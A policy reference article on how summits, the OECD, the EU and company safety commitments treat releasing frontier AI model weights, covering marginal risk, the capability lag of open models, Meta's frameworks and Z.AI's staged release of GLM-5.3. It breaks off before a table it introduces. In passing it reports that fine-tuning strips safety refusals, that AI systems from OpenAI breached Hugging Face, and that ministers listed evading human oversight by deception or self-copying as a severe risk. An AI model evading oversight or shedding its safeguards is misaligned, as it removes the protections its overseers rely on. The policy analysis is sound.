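# International forums on frontier AI safety and the release of open model weights

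## Open model weights and the forums that discuss them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access, or publish them so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Since 2023 governments have discussed that choice, along with other risks of the most capable models, at a series of international summits, in the United Nations, the G7, the OECD and the European Union, and in new bodies that China leads. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reviewed national and international policy in *Beyond the Binary* for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should release an advanced model openly.

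### What a release contains

A language model turns a user's words into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result into the next piece of text. The weights are numbers set during training, when computers process enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights slightly each time the model predicts badly. Training takes a great deal of money and computing power, but it produces a set of files that anyone who has them can use to run the model without repeating the training.

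Users of a closed model never receive its weights. They send requests to the company's servers, and the company can read or refuse a request, ban the user, or change the model at any time. With an open-weight model, users download the weights from a public repository such as Hugging Face and run the model on machines they choose. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new material, for instance to improve its Swahili or its knowledge of tax law.

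A fully open-source model includes the weights, enough of the code and information about the data to study how the developer made it, and a licence to change and share it. With the weights alone, people can alter a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. Many official texts use "open source" to mean open weights. *AI openness*, an article from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly high-income states, calls the usual terms imprecise for this reason. It treats openness as a spectrum on which a developer can open or restrict code, documentation and data separately. By the OECD's count, open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) in 2025.

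Most open-weight models raise few of the questions discussed below. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. The dispute in international forums is about the small group of models at or near the frontier, meaning the highest level of capability at the time.

### Why release is a policy question of its own

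A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own GLM models, so it comes partly from people with a commercial interest in openness. Because release is irreversible, a developer who publishes too early cannot correct the mistake, whereas waiting too long delays the benefits. Even ordinary fixes are harder to deliver, because a developer can update a closed model for every user at once, but a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it.

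Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it also has no way to monitor how people use the model or to make sure that text and images from it are labeled as AI-generated. A company that runs a closed model can look for patterns of abuse and trace them to an account, although Tse and colleagues note that providers see little of what customers build on top of their models.

Companies put filters around closed models and train the models to refuse harmful requests. The filters run on the company's servers, so a downloaded copy comes without them. The refusals depend on the weights, and fine-tuning can weaken or remove these refusals at low cost. Even fine-tuning on harmless material can erode them by accident, without the user noticing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, and in the experiments for its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight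 Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), safeguards hardly hindered the testers' work with recent open-weight models. The largest models need expensive computers and skilled staff, which offers some protection, and Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But that protection fades as smaller models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less, according to its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

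International forums discuss open model weights because people in other countries can download them as soon as they are posted. A government can forbid its own companies to publish a model, but it has little control over a file that a foreign company has already put online. Licence terms do not solve this problem. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adapted Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it. They also observe that one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes its equivalent after minimal evaluation. Caution in one country therefore achieves little unless other countries are also cautious.

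### What openness gives

Some research is impossible without access to a model's weights. Scientists who study how a model works internally need to see and change them, but a company's servers return only the model's answers. AISI's Model Transparency team uses open weights for part of its work. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims about a model, look for biases and flaws, and test attacks with the tools a real attacker would have.

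Open weights also let a hospital or defence ministry run a model on its own premises, without sending any data to a foreign company or needing an internet connection. Local developers can adapt the model to languages and professions that large companies neglect.

Lower cost is the easiest benefit of open weights to measure. AISI compared the cost, at advertised prices, of one long run of a simulated cyberattack. It was about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two closed models from Anthropic, against an estimated $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both open-weight. The comparison is rough because AISI ran the open models through other hosts, whose prices may differ, and the models did not get equally far in the attack. Savings of this size can still determine whether a university or small firm goes ahead with a project.

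The fourth benefit is independence. The provider of a closed model can raise its price, change its behaviour or withdraw it, whereas a downloaded copy stays as it is. Open weights also make it easier for new competitors to enter the market, and they give countries without a large AI company a model they can study and govern themselves. Network defenders benefit too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, finds this overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

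It is hard to say how large these benefits are in total. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of open-weight models and had to infer it from work in related fields, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run.

### Marginal risk

Because listing a model's risks and benefits is not enough to decide whether to publish it, researchers and officials often ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Suppose a new model can write convincing fraudulent emails in forty languages. If several downloadable models already do this equally well, publishing another adds almost no risk, however much harm the emails cause. Releasing a model that can break into a company's network unaided would add a great deal of risk if no downloadable model could already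 do so.

Estimates of the added risk from releasing a model's weights depend heavily on the baseline. The OECD's article suggests that this risk may be small when people can already get the same capability from closed commercial systems. That is sound if the safeguards on those systems fail. If the safeguards work, publishing the weights gives would-be attackers a capability they did not have, and the right comparison is with models that are already open. The OECD names two other weaknesses of marginal risk assessment: what counts as an added risk differs between countries and sectors, and repeated comparisons can raise tolerance for harm, which it calls the "boiling frog" effect. If every developer measures its model against the most permissive release so far, each increase in risk looks small while the total keeps growing. The OECD concludes that marginal assessment should be part of a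 broader system of risk management and should not decide a release alone.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The baseline moves as open-weight models improve, so the gap between them and the best closed models matters to any rule on release. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that gap at four months on average, using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model and measured back to the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in as few as 5% of statistical resamplings. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the average gap was six months.

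Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Leading companies also do not always release their best models, so the index does not include them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may degrade their performance and make the gap look larger.

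In July 2026, AISI found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattacks, the ability that worries many governments most. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 tasks in fields such as cryptography and finding software flaws, where GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February. The higher one comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In one 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on few simulations, none with active defenders. AISI also did little to draw out the open models' best performance, so they may be somewhat stronger than these results suggest. The figures do not cover biology or any other field.

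They also could not show whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provided an early answer with a joint test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, significantly below the most recent frontier models.

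Other measurements of how far open-weight models lag vary more widely. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model six months older, though the difference on cyber tasks was only four months. It had earlier found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind. The newest figures, from 3 December, are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used a single index. It found the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. In a press forecast rather than a measurement, Tom's Hardware's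 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* had suggested about a week earlier that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips.

Open models' measured lag behind closed models varies too much between tests to support one number, but every measurement falls between about three and eight months. The summits have taken place six to twelve months apart. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model just after one summit could therefore appear in a freely downloadable model before the next.

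### The forums

The forums differ in membership and in what their texts can require. Most produce soft law, meaning declarations, codes and pledges that are not legally binding.

| Forum | Members | Legal force | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits: Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025), New Delhi (2026) | Governments that choose to sign; 28 states and the EU at Bletchley Park, 64 signatories in Paris | None | Declarations |
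| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | Companies; 16 at signing | None | Pledges to publish and follow safety frameworks |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with advisers from about 30 countries | None | Reviews of the scientific evidence |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government bodies that test models | None | Joint tests and methods |
| United Nations | 193 member states | None for its AI panel and dialogue | Scientific Panel on AI; Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
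| G7 | Seven states and the EU | None | Hiroshima Process code of conduct (2023) |
| OECD | Mostly high-income states | None | AI Principles; guidance on openness |
| European Union | 27 member states | Binding law | AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice |
| China's forums: World AI Conference, World AI Cooperation Organization | Conference participants; states that join the organisation | None for the action plan | Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) |

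A forum's membership matters as much as the legal force of its commitments. China, home of the leading open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. The United States belongs to both, but neither it nor the United Kingdom signed the Paris declaration.

### A scale for judging agreement

Texts from these forums can sound alike and still commit their signatories to very different things. To compare them, this reference uses a five-step scale of its own, which no forum has adopted:

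1. The text mentions open weights.
2. It states shared benefits and risks.
3. It asks for specified checks before release.
4. It sets a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra measures, or no release, must follow.
5. It binds those who release models, and someone verifies that they comply.

A sentence praising open-source AI reaches the first step. The second requires an account of both sides that all the signatories accept. A call for "responsible" release also stays at the second step, because it specifies no check. A request that developers test a model for help with cyberattacks, and test it again after fine-tuning, would reach the third. Developers could still publish the model whatever the results, so the fourth step requires a threshold that ties the release decision to them. The fifth requires both a legal duty and checks that developers comply with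 it.

The scale measures how much governments or companies have agreed, but a higher step is not always a better policy. Someone who thinks the benefits of openness far outweigh its risks might want the forums to stop at the second step.

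## The summit declarations from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, and each ended with a non-binding declaration. Diplomats negotiate such texts phrase by phrase, so the wording is a fair guide to what governments could agree on at the time. None of the declarations contains the word "weights", and only the last two refer to open models or open-source AI.

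| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Wording closest to open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Signed | Signed | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 states and the EU; ministers: 27 states and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | "publicly available" models |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission at first; later 64 signatories | Did not sign | Signed | "open AI models" |
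| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 states, the EU and a UN agency at first; later 91 signatories | Signed | Signed | "Open-source AI applications" |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The United Kingdom called the first summit specifically to discuss frontier AI, and the resulting declaration expresses the most alarm of the four. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns that the most significant capabilities of frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They assigned developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing and "other appropriate measures". They gave themselves the looser task of building a shared scientific understanding of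 the risks and writing national policies that could differ from country to country.

The declaration contains nothing on open-source models. The word "open" appears once, where governments promise to contribute "in an open manner" to wider discussions. A developer that plans to publish its weights has the same general responsibility to test as any other frontier developer, and the signatories asked nothing more of it.

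Delegates at Bletchley discussed open models. *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK government's account of the meeting as its chair, lists eight "more ambitious" matters for later summits. The sixth is a debate about open-source models, which "might pose particular risks for safety but might also promote innovation and transparency". The second is a suggestion that governments presume models dangerous until proven safe, perhaps only those above certain capability thresholds. Combined, the two would have made a rule on releasing weights, at the fourth step of the five-step scale, but the summary lists them separately and no later declaration combined them.

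The most cautious language about open models in the summit series comes from the first day's roundtables, which the UK government summarised in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). In a session on unpredictable advances in capability, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, participants credited open models with transparency and help for research, but noted that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after release. They thought this deserved "particular concern" and called for an open discussion to balance risks and benefits. Participants in a session on international cooperation observed that open-source models can spread quickly between countries. Those at the scientists' roundtable wanted to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and added that the size of the model matters. Open-source models were also on the agenda of a session for national policymakers, but its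 summary doesn't mention them, and neither do the UK government's summaries of the second day.

No government signed these notes. The UK published them as chair of the summit and stated that they were not its own policy. As a record of conversation, they reach the second step of the scale because they set out benefits and risks together, while the declaration does not reach the first step.

One agreement on the second day could have affected open releases directly. Ten states and the EU met ten companies to discuss safety testing. China was not among the states. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Meta and Mistral AI, which had both published model weights, among the companies. According to the chair's summary, the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and a number of countries and companies agreed that governments should lead tests before release.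 The agreement mattered more for Meta and Mistral than for companies that could withdraw a model after release, but it was voluntary, and the chair's summary contains no special terms for open models.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gathered signatures for a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which appeared on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa. They accepted that people can abuse open models, but argued that people can abuse proprietary ones too and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called it naive, or worse, to think that tight proprietary control was the only protection against large-scale harm. They also warned that governments could concentrate power in a few companies by rushing into the wrong kind of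 regulation. IoT World Today's *5 Takeaways From UK AI Safety Summit* listed the dissent of the "Open Source AI Crowd" among the summit's main points.

The Mozilla statement and Zeng's roundtable are largely compatible, since a model can benefit from outside scrutiny and still be impossible to recall after release. The two sides disagreed about which point should carry more weight, and in 2023 they had little evidence to settle the question.

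Support for openness also came from inside the summit. China's vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, called at Bletchley Park for making AI technologies public "under open-source terms", as ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reported. He also called for developing countries to have a greater voice in AI governance. The pairing of openness and development reappeared in Paris and New Delhi.

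### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit produced three texts, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources collected in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten states and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 states and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley Park but signed none of the Seoul texts.

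The leaders' declaration is general. It calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and on frontier AI it mostly notes the commitments that companies made at the same summit. The ministers went further than any other group in the series in describing what would make a model too dangerous. They identified two abilities that could pose severe risks. One is meaningfully helping non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. Their examples do not include cyberattacks, which had been among the main worries at Bletchley Park.

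The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. This was the closest that governments in the summit series came to the fourth step of the scale, but the plan set no thresholds, and the ministers did not link it to any decision about publishing weights.

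None of the Seoul texts contains the term "open source". "Openness" appears once, as a principle for cooperation between governments. The ministers came closest to addressing open weights when they accepted a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available frontier AI models or systems". That phrase covers downloadable models, but it also covers chatbots that anyone can use on a company's website. A government that wanted to regulate open-weight models could cite it, and one that did not could reasonably reply that it had never agreed to discuss them.

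The ministers' criteria for judging risk would have affected open models if anyone had applied them. One criterion is how well a model's safeguards resist attack and manipulation. Because fine-tuning can remove safeguards, an open-weight model would usually do worse on this criterion than the same model kept on a company's servers. Another criterion is "reach", and a file that anyone can copy may spread further than its developer can track. The ministers did not draw either conclusion. In the innovation section of their statement, they promised to ease access to AI resources for small firms, universities and individuals while protecting intellectual property. Easier access is one of the usual arguments for open weights, but the ministers did not mention open weights there either.

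### Paris, February 2025

France held the third summit, the AI Action Summit, with India as co-organiser and gave it a different purpose, as the name shows. The summit's statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) begins with sustainable development and the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI. It was also the first summit declaration to mention open models. Its signatories based their work on science, policy standards and "solutions", and described the solutions as "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks".

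The phrase is clumsy and unclear. The signatories did not say how open a model must be to count as open. The only condition is compliance with national frameworks, which has no effect in a country without rules on release. In a later passage, the signatories commit to ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Here "open" could equally describe a model, a market or a way of making policy.

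The signatories wanted to avoid "market concentration" and to help developing countries build their own AI. Published weights can serve both aims. France also had its own reasons. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, looked ahead to the French summit and noted that open-source AI was already a core element of France's national strategy in 2023.

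Frontier risk almost disappeared from the statement, which does not use the word "frontier". The signatories promised to keep addressing only AI's risks to "information integrity", such as disinformation. They praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The statement does not include the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by this date. It reaches only the first step of the scale because it mentions open models without discussing their risks.

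Most of the new activity went into what the organisers called public-interest AI, which serves shared needs and remains available as a public good. Founding members launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to connect scattered public and private projects and to support work on data, models, openness, auditing and computing power. France, philanthropic foundations and companies also launched Current AI, a partnership with about $400 million in initial commitments and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories on jobs. In *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), the French Ministry for Ecological Transition announced a further coalition on AI and the environment with 91 partners, including 37 technology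 companies. The public-interest projects could pay for more open models and better audits of them, but none of these bodies was responsible for deciding whether a frontier model was safe to publish.

The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the summit's statement. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The two governments thus had nearly opposite reasons for not signing, since Britain wanted more on security and the United States wanted less regulation. Neither explanation was based on open models, so the refusals are weak evidence of what either government thought about them.

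### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit recovered the signatures that Paris had lost. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), in the copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The states include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91.

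The declaration mentions open-source AI in one sentence, in the part on economic growth. The endorsers agreed that "Open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate", along with the wide spread of AI use cases, can help AI systems scale, be replicated in new places and adapt to different sectors.

This is weaker support than it may seem, because the sentence is about applications, and an open-source application need not contain an open-weight model. A clinic's appointment software, for example, could have public code and still send questions to a closed model on a company's servers. The endorsers also said only that such applications "can contribute" to certain benefits, and did not promise to fund or publish anything.

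The only limit on the sentence is "where appropriate", which does not amount to a safety condition. The endorsers did not say who decides what is appropriate or on what grounds. A cautious government can read the phrase as permission to restrict dangerous models, while another can read it as a reminder that some firms prefer to keep their products closed. The sentence already had its final wording in a revised draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which the Council of the EU circulated to its telecommunications working party on 10 February. That was more than a week before the summit, so the phrase was not a last-minute compromise.

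The final text does not contain the words "frontier", "risk" or "safety". Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" treats security as a foundation for trust and economic benefit, and mentions "industry-led voluntary measures" before policy frameworks. The endorsers considered it important to better understand "potential security aspects", but did not name any. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Developers could use such tools to test a model before publishing it, but the endorsers did not ask them to.

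The endorsers also took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for access to basic AI resources. Diplomats usually "take note" of a document to acknowledge it without adopting it. The declaration is a few pages long, uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and contains little that any government could call regulation. This may help explain why the United States endorsed it a year after refusing to sign in Paris.

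### From caution to support?

The summit declarations only partly support the view that governments began by worrying about open models and ended by supporting them. That view is a natural extension of how observers often describe the series, as a move away from safety. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*, for example, associates Bletchley Park with existential risk, Seoul with innovation and security, Paris with economic and social impact, and New Delhi with development and inclusion.

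The declarations' warnings about danger weakened over time. Governments wrote of catastrophic harm in 2023 and of severe risks, with named capabilities, in 2024. In Paris in 2025 they referred only to information integrity, and in New Delhi in 2026 only to unspecified security aspects. Over the same period, they began to write favourably about openness, first about "open AI models" and then, more cautiously, about open-source applications. Their support for openness was strongest in Paris and slightly weaker in New Delhi.

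The governments never agreed on a cautious position about open models, so they had none to abandon later. The warning that nobody can recall a released model comes from a roundtable summary, and neither that warning nor the chair's note of a debate entered a declaration. Wu's speech and the Mozilla statement supported open models from the start. The signed texts did not mention open models at first and later approved of them briefly. No summit declaration has mentioned fine-tuning, staged release, or a test that a developer should run before publishing a model's weights.

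Much of the change reflects who hosted each summit. Each host prepared the agenda and had its own priorities. Britain was worried about frontier AI, France was pursuing an industrial strategy, and India wanted wide access. France and India had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, and nothing in the later texts withdraws those commitments. The declarations contain no sign that the dozens of signatory governments weighed the risks of open models, so they are not evidence that those governments found the risks small.

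The United States and China, whose companies make the leading open-weight models, have never both signed a summit declaration that covers both open models and frontier risk. The only declarations they have both signed are Bletchley Park's, which does not address open models, and New Delhi's, which does not address frontier risk. The United States did not sign the only declaration that refers to "open AI models", and China did not sign the only one with a plan for capability thresholds.

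Some governments have since addressed frontier risk again outside the summit series, in the Paris Call of November 2026. Libnanews' *Sicurezza internazionale dell'AI* (2026) describes it as an appeal by states and companies for independent evaluations and better incident reporting.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications set out the plans in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and there are two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The word "safe" is back in the official language, though so far only in the title of a priority. Preparatory events will run in the months before the summit. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory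 CERN, to lead the work.

Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, has kept expectations modest. He wants a joint declaration that governments can develop further at the following summit, in the United Arab Emirates in 2028, and he favours as little regulation as possible, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) reported that Switzerland would rather receive ministers responsible for AI than heads of state, to keep the talks concrete. When he announced the date in July, Rösti said he also plans to press for developing countries to take part and for governance that works in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

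Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, argued in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the Geneva summit should lay an international foundation for dealing with extreme risks, as states have done for nuclear energy and for chemical and biological hazards. He also wants independent laboratories to test models, because manufacturers now largely check their own. Members of every parliamentary group backed a motion for a more ambitious summit, and he says the government supports it.

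The announced priorities do not mention open models, but Switzerland has its own open-source language model, Apertus. Andrey proposes it as part of the Swiss contribution to a shared international research effort modelled on CERN.

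## The company commitments made at Seoul in 2024

Companies at the 2024 Seoul summit promised to set their own thresholds for severe risk. Ministers there planned to propose thresholds too, but the next summit's statement contained none. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The other seven are Cohere, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government had added more organisations to the list by 7 February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit that month.

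At least four of the first 16 signatories were known for publishing model weights. Meta had its Llama models, and the French company Mistral AI had built its reputation on open weights. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, makes the GLM models, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi makes the Falcon models. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, were not among the first 16, so the commitments did not cover two of the companies whose open models later came closest to the frontier.

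### What the commitments require of an open release

The signatories made promises about "deploying" frontier models but did not mention open models. Publishing a model's weights is one way to deploy it, and the promises work differently in that case.

Signatories first undertook to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment. They should consider what the model can do, the context in which people will use it, and how well its safeguards withstand foreseeable misuse. The developer of a closed model can test it as customers will use it, filters included, but users can alter a model they have downloaded. Because it is foreseeable that some users will fine-tune away the model's refusals, a serious assessment has to include a copy without safeguards, equipped with the tools an attacker would add. The signatories did not state this explicitly, so a company could test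 only the intact model and still claim to have kept its promise.

Each company also agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", to explain how it chose them, and to give examples. It may base a threshold on capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the deployment context. A company can therefore set a stricter threshold for open release, since a model that is tolerable on its own servers can become intolerable once anyone can download it. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set lower thresholds for models they intend to publish, because restricted access reduces some of a closed model's risk.

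The signatories said thresholds should reflect input from their home governments, where appropriate. For the four companies above, those are the governments of the United States, France, China and the United Arab Emirates. These governments could help set four different limits for models that people can download in any country. Signatories also promised to monitor how close a model comes to a threshold. That is difficult after an open release, because other people can improve the model without telling its developer.

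Signatories also promised to describe how they will keep risks within their thresholds. The commitments give as examples changes to the model's behaviour and "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". A separate list of good practices refers to "proprietary and unreleased" weights. The duty to protect weights therefore ends when the company publishes them. It covers theft and accidental release, but does not address whether a company should release weights deliberately.

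That decision falls under the last of the four main promises. Companies will continue to develop and deploy a model only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below their thresholds. If no safeguards can achieve this, they will not develop or deploy it. The publisher of an open model has to get this judgement right the first time. Instead of abandoning the model, it can also offer access through its own servers without releasing the weights.

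These commitments skip the first two steps of the five-step scale, because they contain nothing about open weights or their benefits and risks. Yet they have the form of the fourth step, because they tie deployment to thresholds, but they do not specify those thresholds, which each company sets alone.

The commitments are also limited to frontier AI, which the signatories defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by several months. A signatory could therefore argue that its open model, however capable, is not frontier AI and that none of the commitments apply to it.

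### Meta's framework and its turn to closed models

Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* a week before the Paris summit and cited the Seoul commitments as its starting point. The framework sorts models into three levels of risk, based on threat scenarios in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. One scenario is a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company.

| Risk level | What the model would do | Meta's response |
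|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enable a threat scenario, with no way to mitigate the risk | Stop development |
| High | Give significant help towards a scenario without enabling it | Do not release |
| Moderate | Give no significant help | Release |

Meta linked levels of danger to release decisions more directly than any summit declaration does. It applied the same three levels to open and closed models, but said it would design its tests around the planned form of release and consider how others might enhance the model. It also said it intended to keep releasing models openly.

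Meta considered only outcomes that a model would "uniquely" enable, meaning those that nobody could already achieve with existing tools at the same scale and cost. The OECD's "boiling frog" warning applies to this marginal-risk test because once another developer has published a model that enables an attack, Meta's next model no longer enables it uniquely.

Meta's conduct was also hard to check. Özcan and colleagues found that the company had released its most advanced open-weight series without publishing an assessment of it against the framework, which did not require Meta to publish one.

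Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the first version in April 2026 and addressed both problems, at least on paper. The critical threshold now covers models that would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which could include a model even when rivals offer similar help. Meta added loss of control to its list of catastrophic risks. It also promised a public preparedness report, with test results and the reasons for its decision, for every frontier release, closed or open. If a model moves from closed to open, Meta will update the report, because the change can materially alter the earlier assessment. But Meta only has to publish the report "in a timely manner", so outsiders may not see it until the weights are already public.

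The new framework's passage on transparency no longer includes the sentence about continuing to release models openly. Meta announced the framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), alongside Muse Spark, a model whose weights it did not release. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the decision as a turn away from Meta's role as the leading American champion of open weights and a significant loss for developers who had built on Llama. It attributed the decision to Meta's product ambitions, so safety was probably not the main reason.

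Muse Spark shows why the form of release matters. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological abilities were likely to reach the "high risk" category before safeguards were applied. It then added several layers of protection, judged the remaining risk acceptable, and released the model inside its Meta AI service. Meta could not have relied on all of those protections in a downloadable copy. By September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, the company had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 but still planned to release those of version 1.2.

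Mistral did much less to meet its promise. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025, five months after the deadline, that Mistral offered only a framework for moderating users' inputs and no further testing of capabilities. Such filters protect Mistral's own service but not downloaded copies of its models. Mistral had by then reportedly committed to the EU's Code of Practice, which requires more.

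### Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3

The clearest case of a signatory delaying an open release for safety is that of the Chinese company Z.AI, which announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back its weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.AI planned to give access first to a small group of launch partners, then widen the group, and to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI has ties to Z.AI, with which it wrote its framework on open-weight risk.

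Z.AI was concerned about GLM-5.3's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had trained the model to find them, but the model card for *GLM-5.3* states that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The table gives Z.AI's own results, with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 for comparison. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can turn flaws into working attacks.

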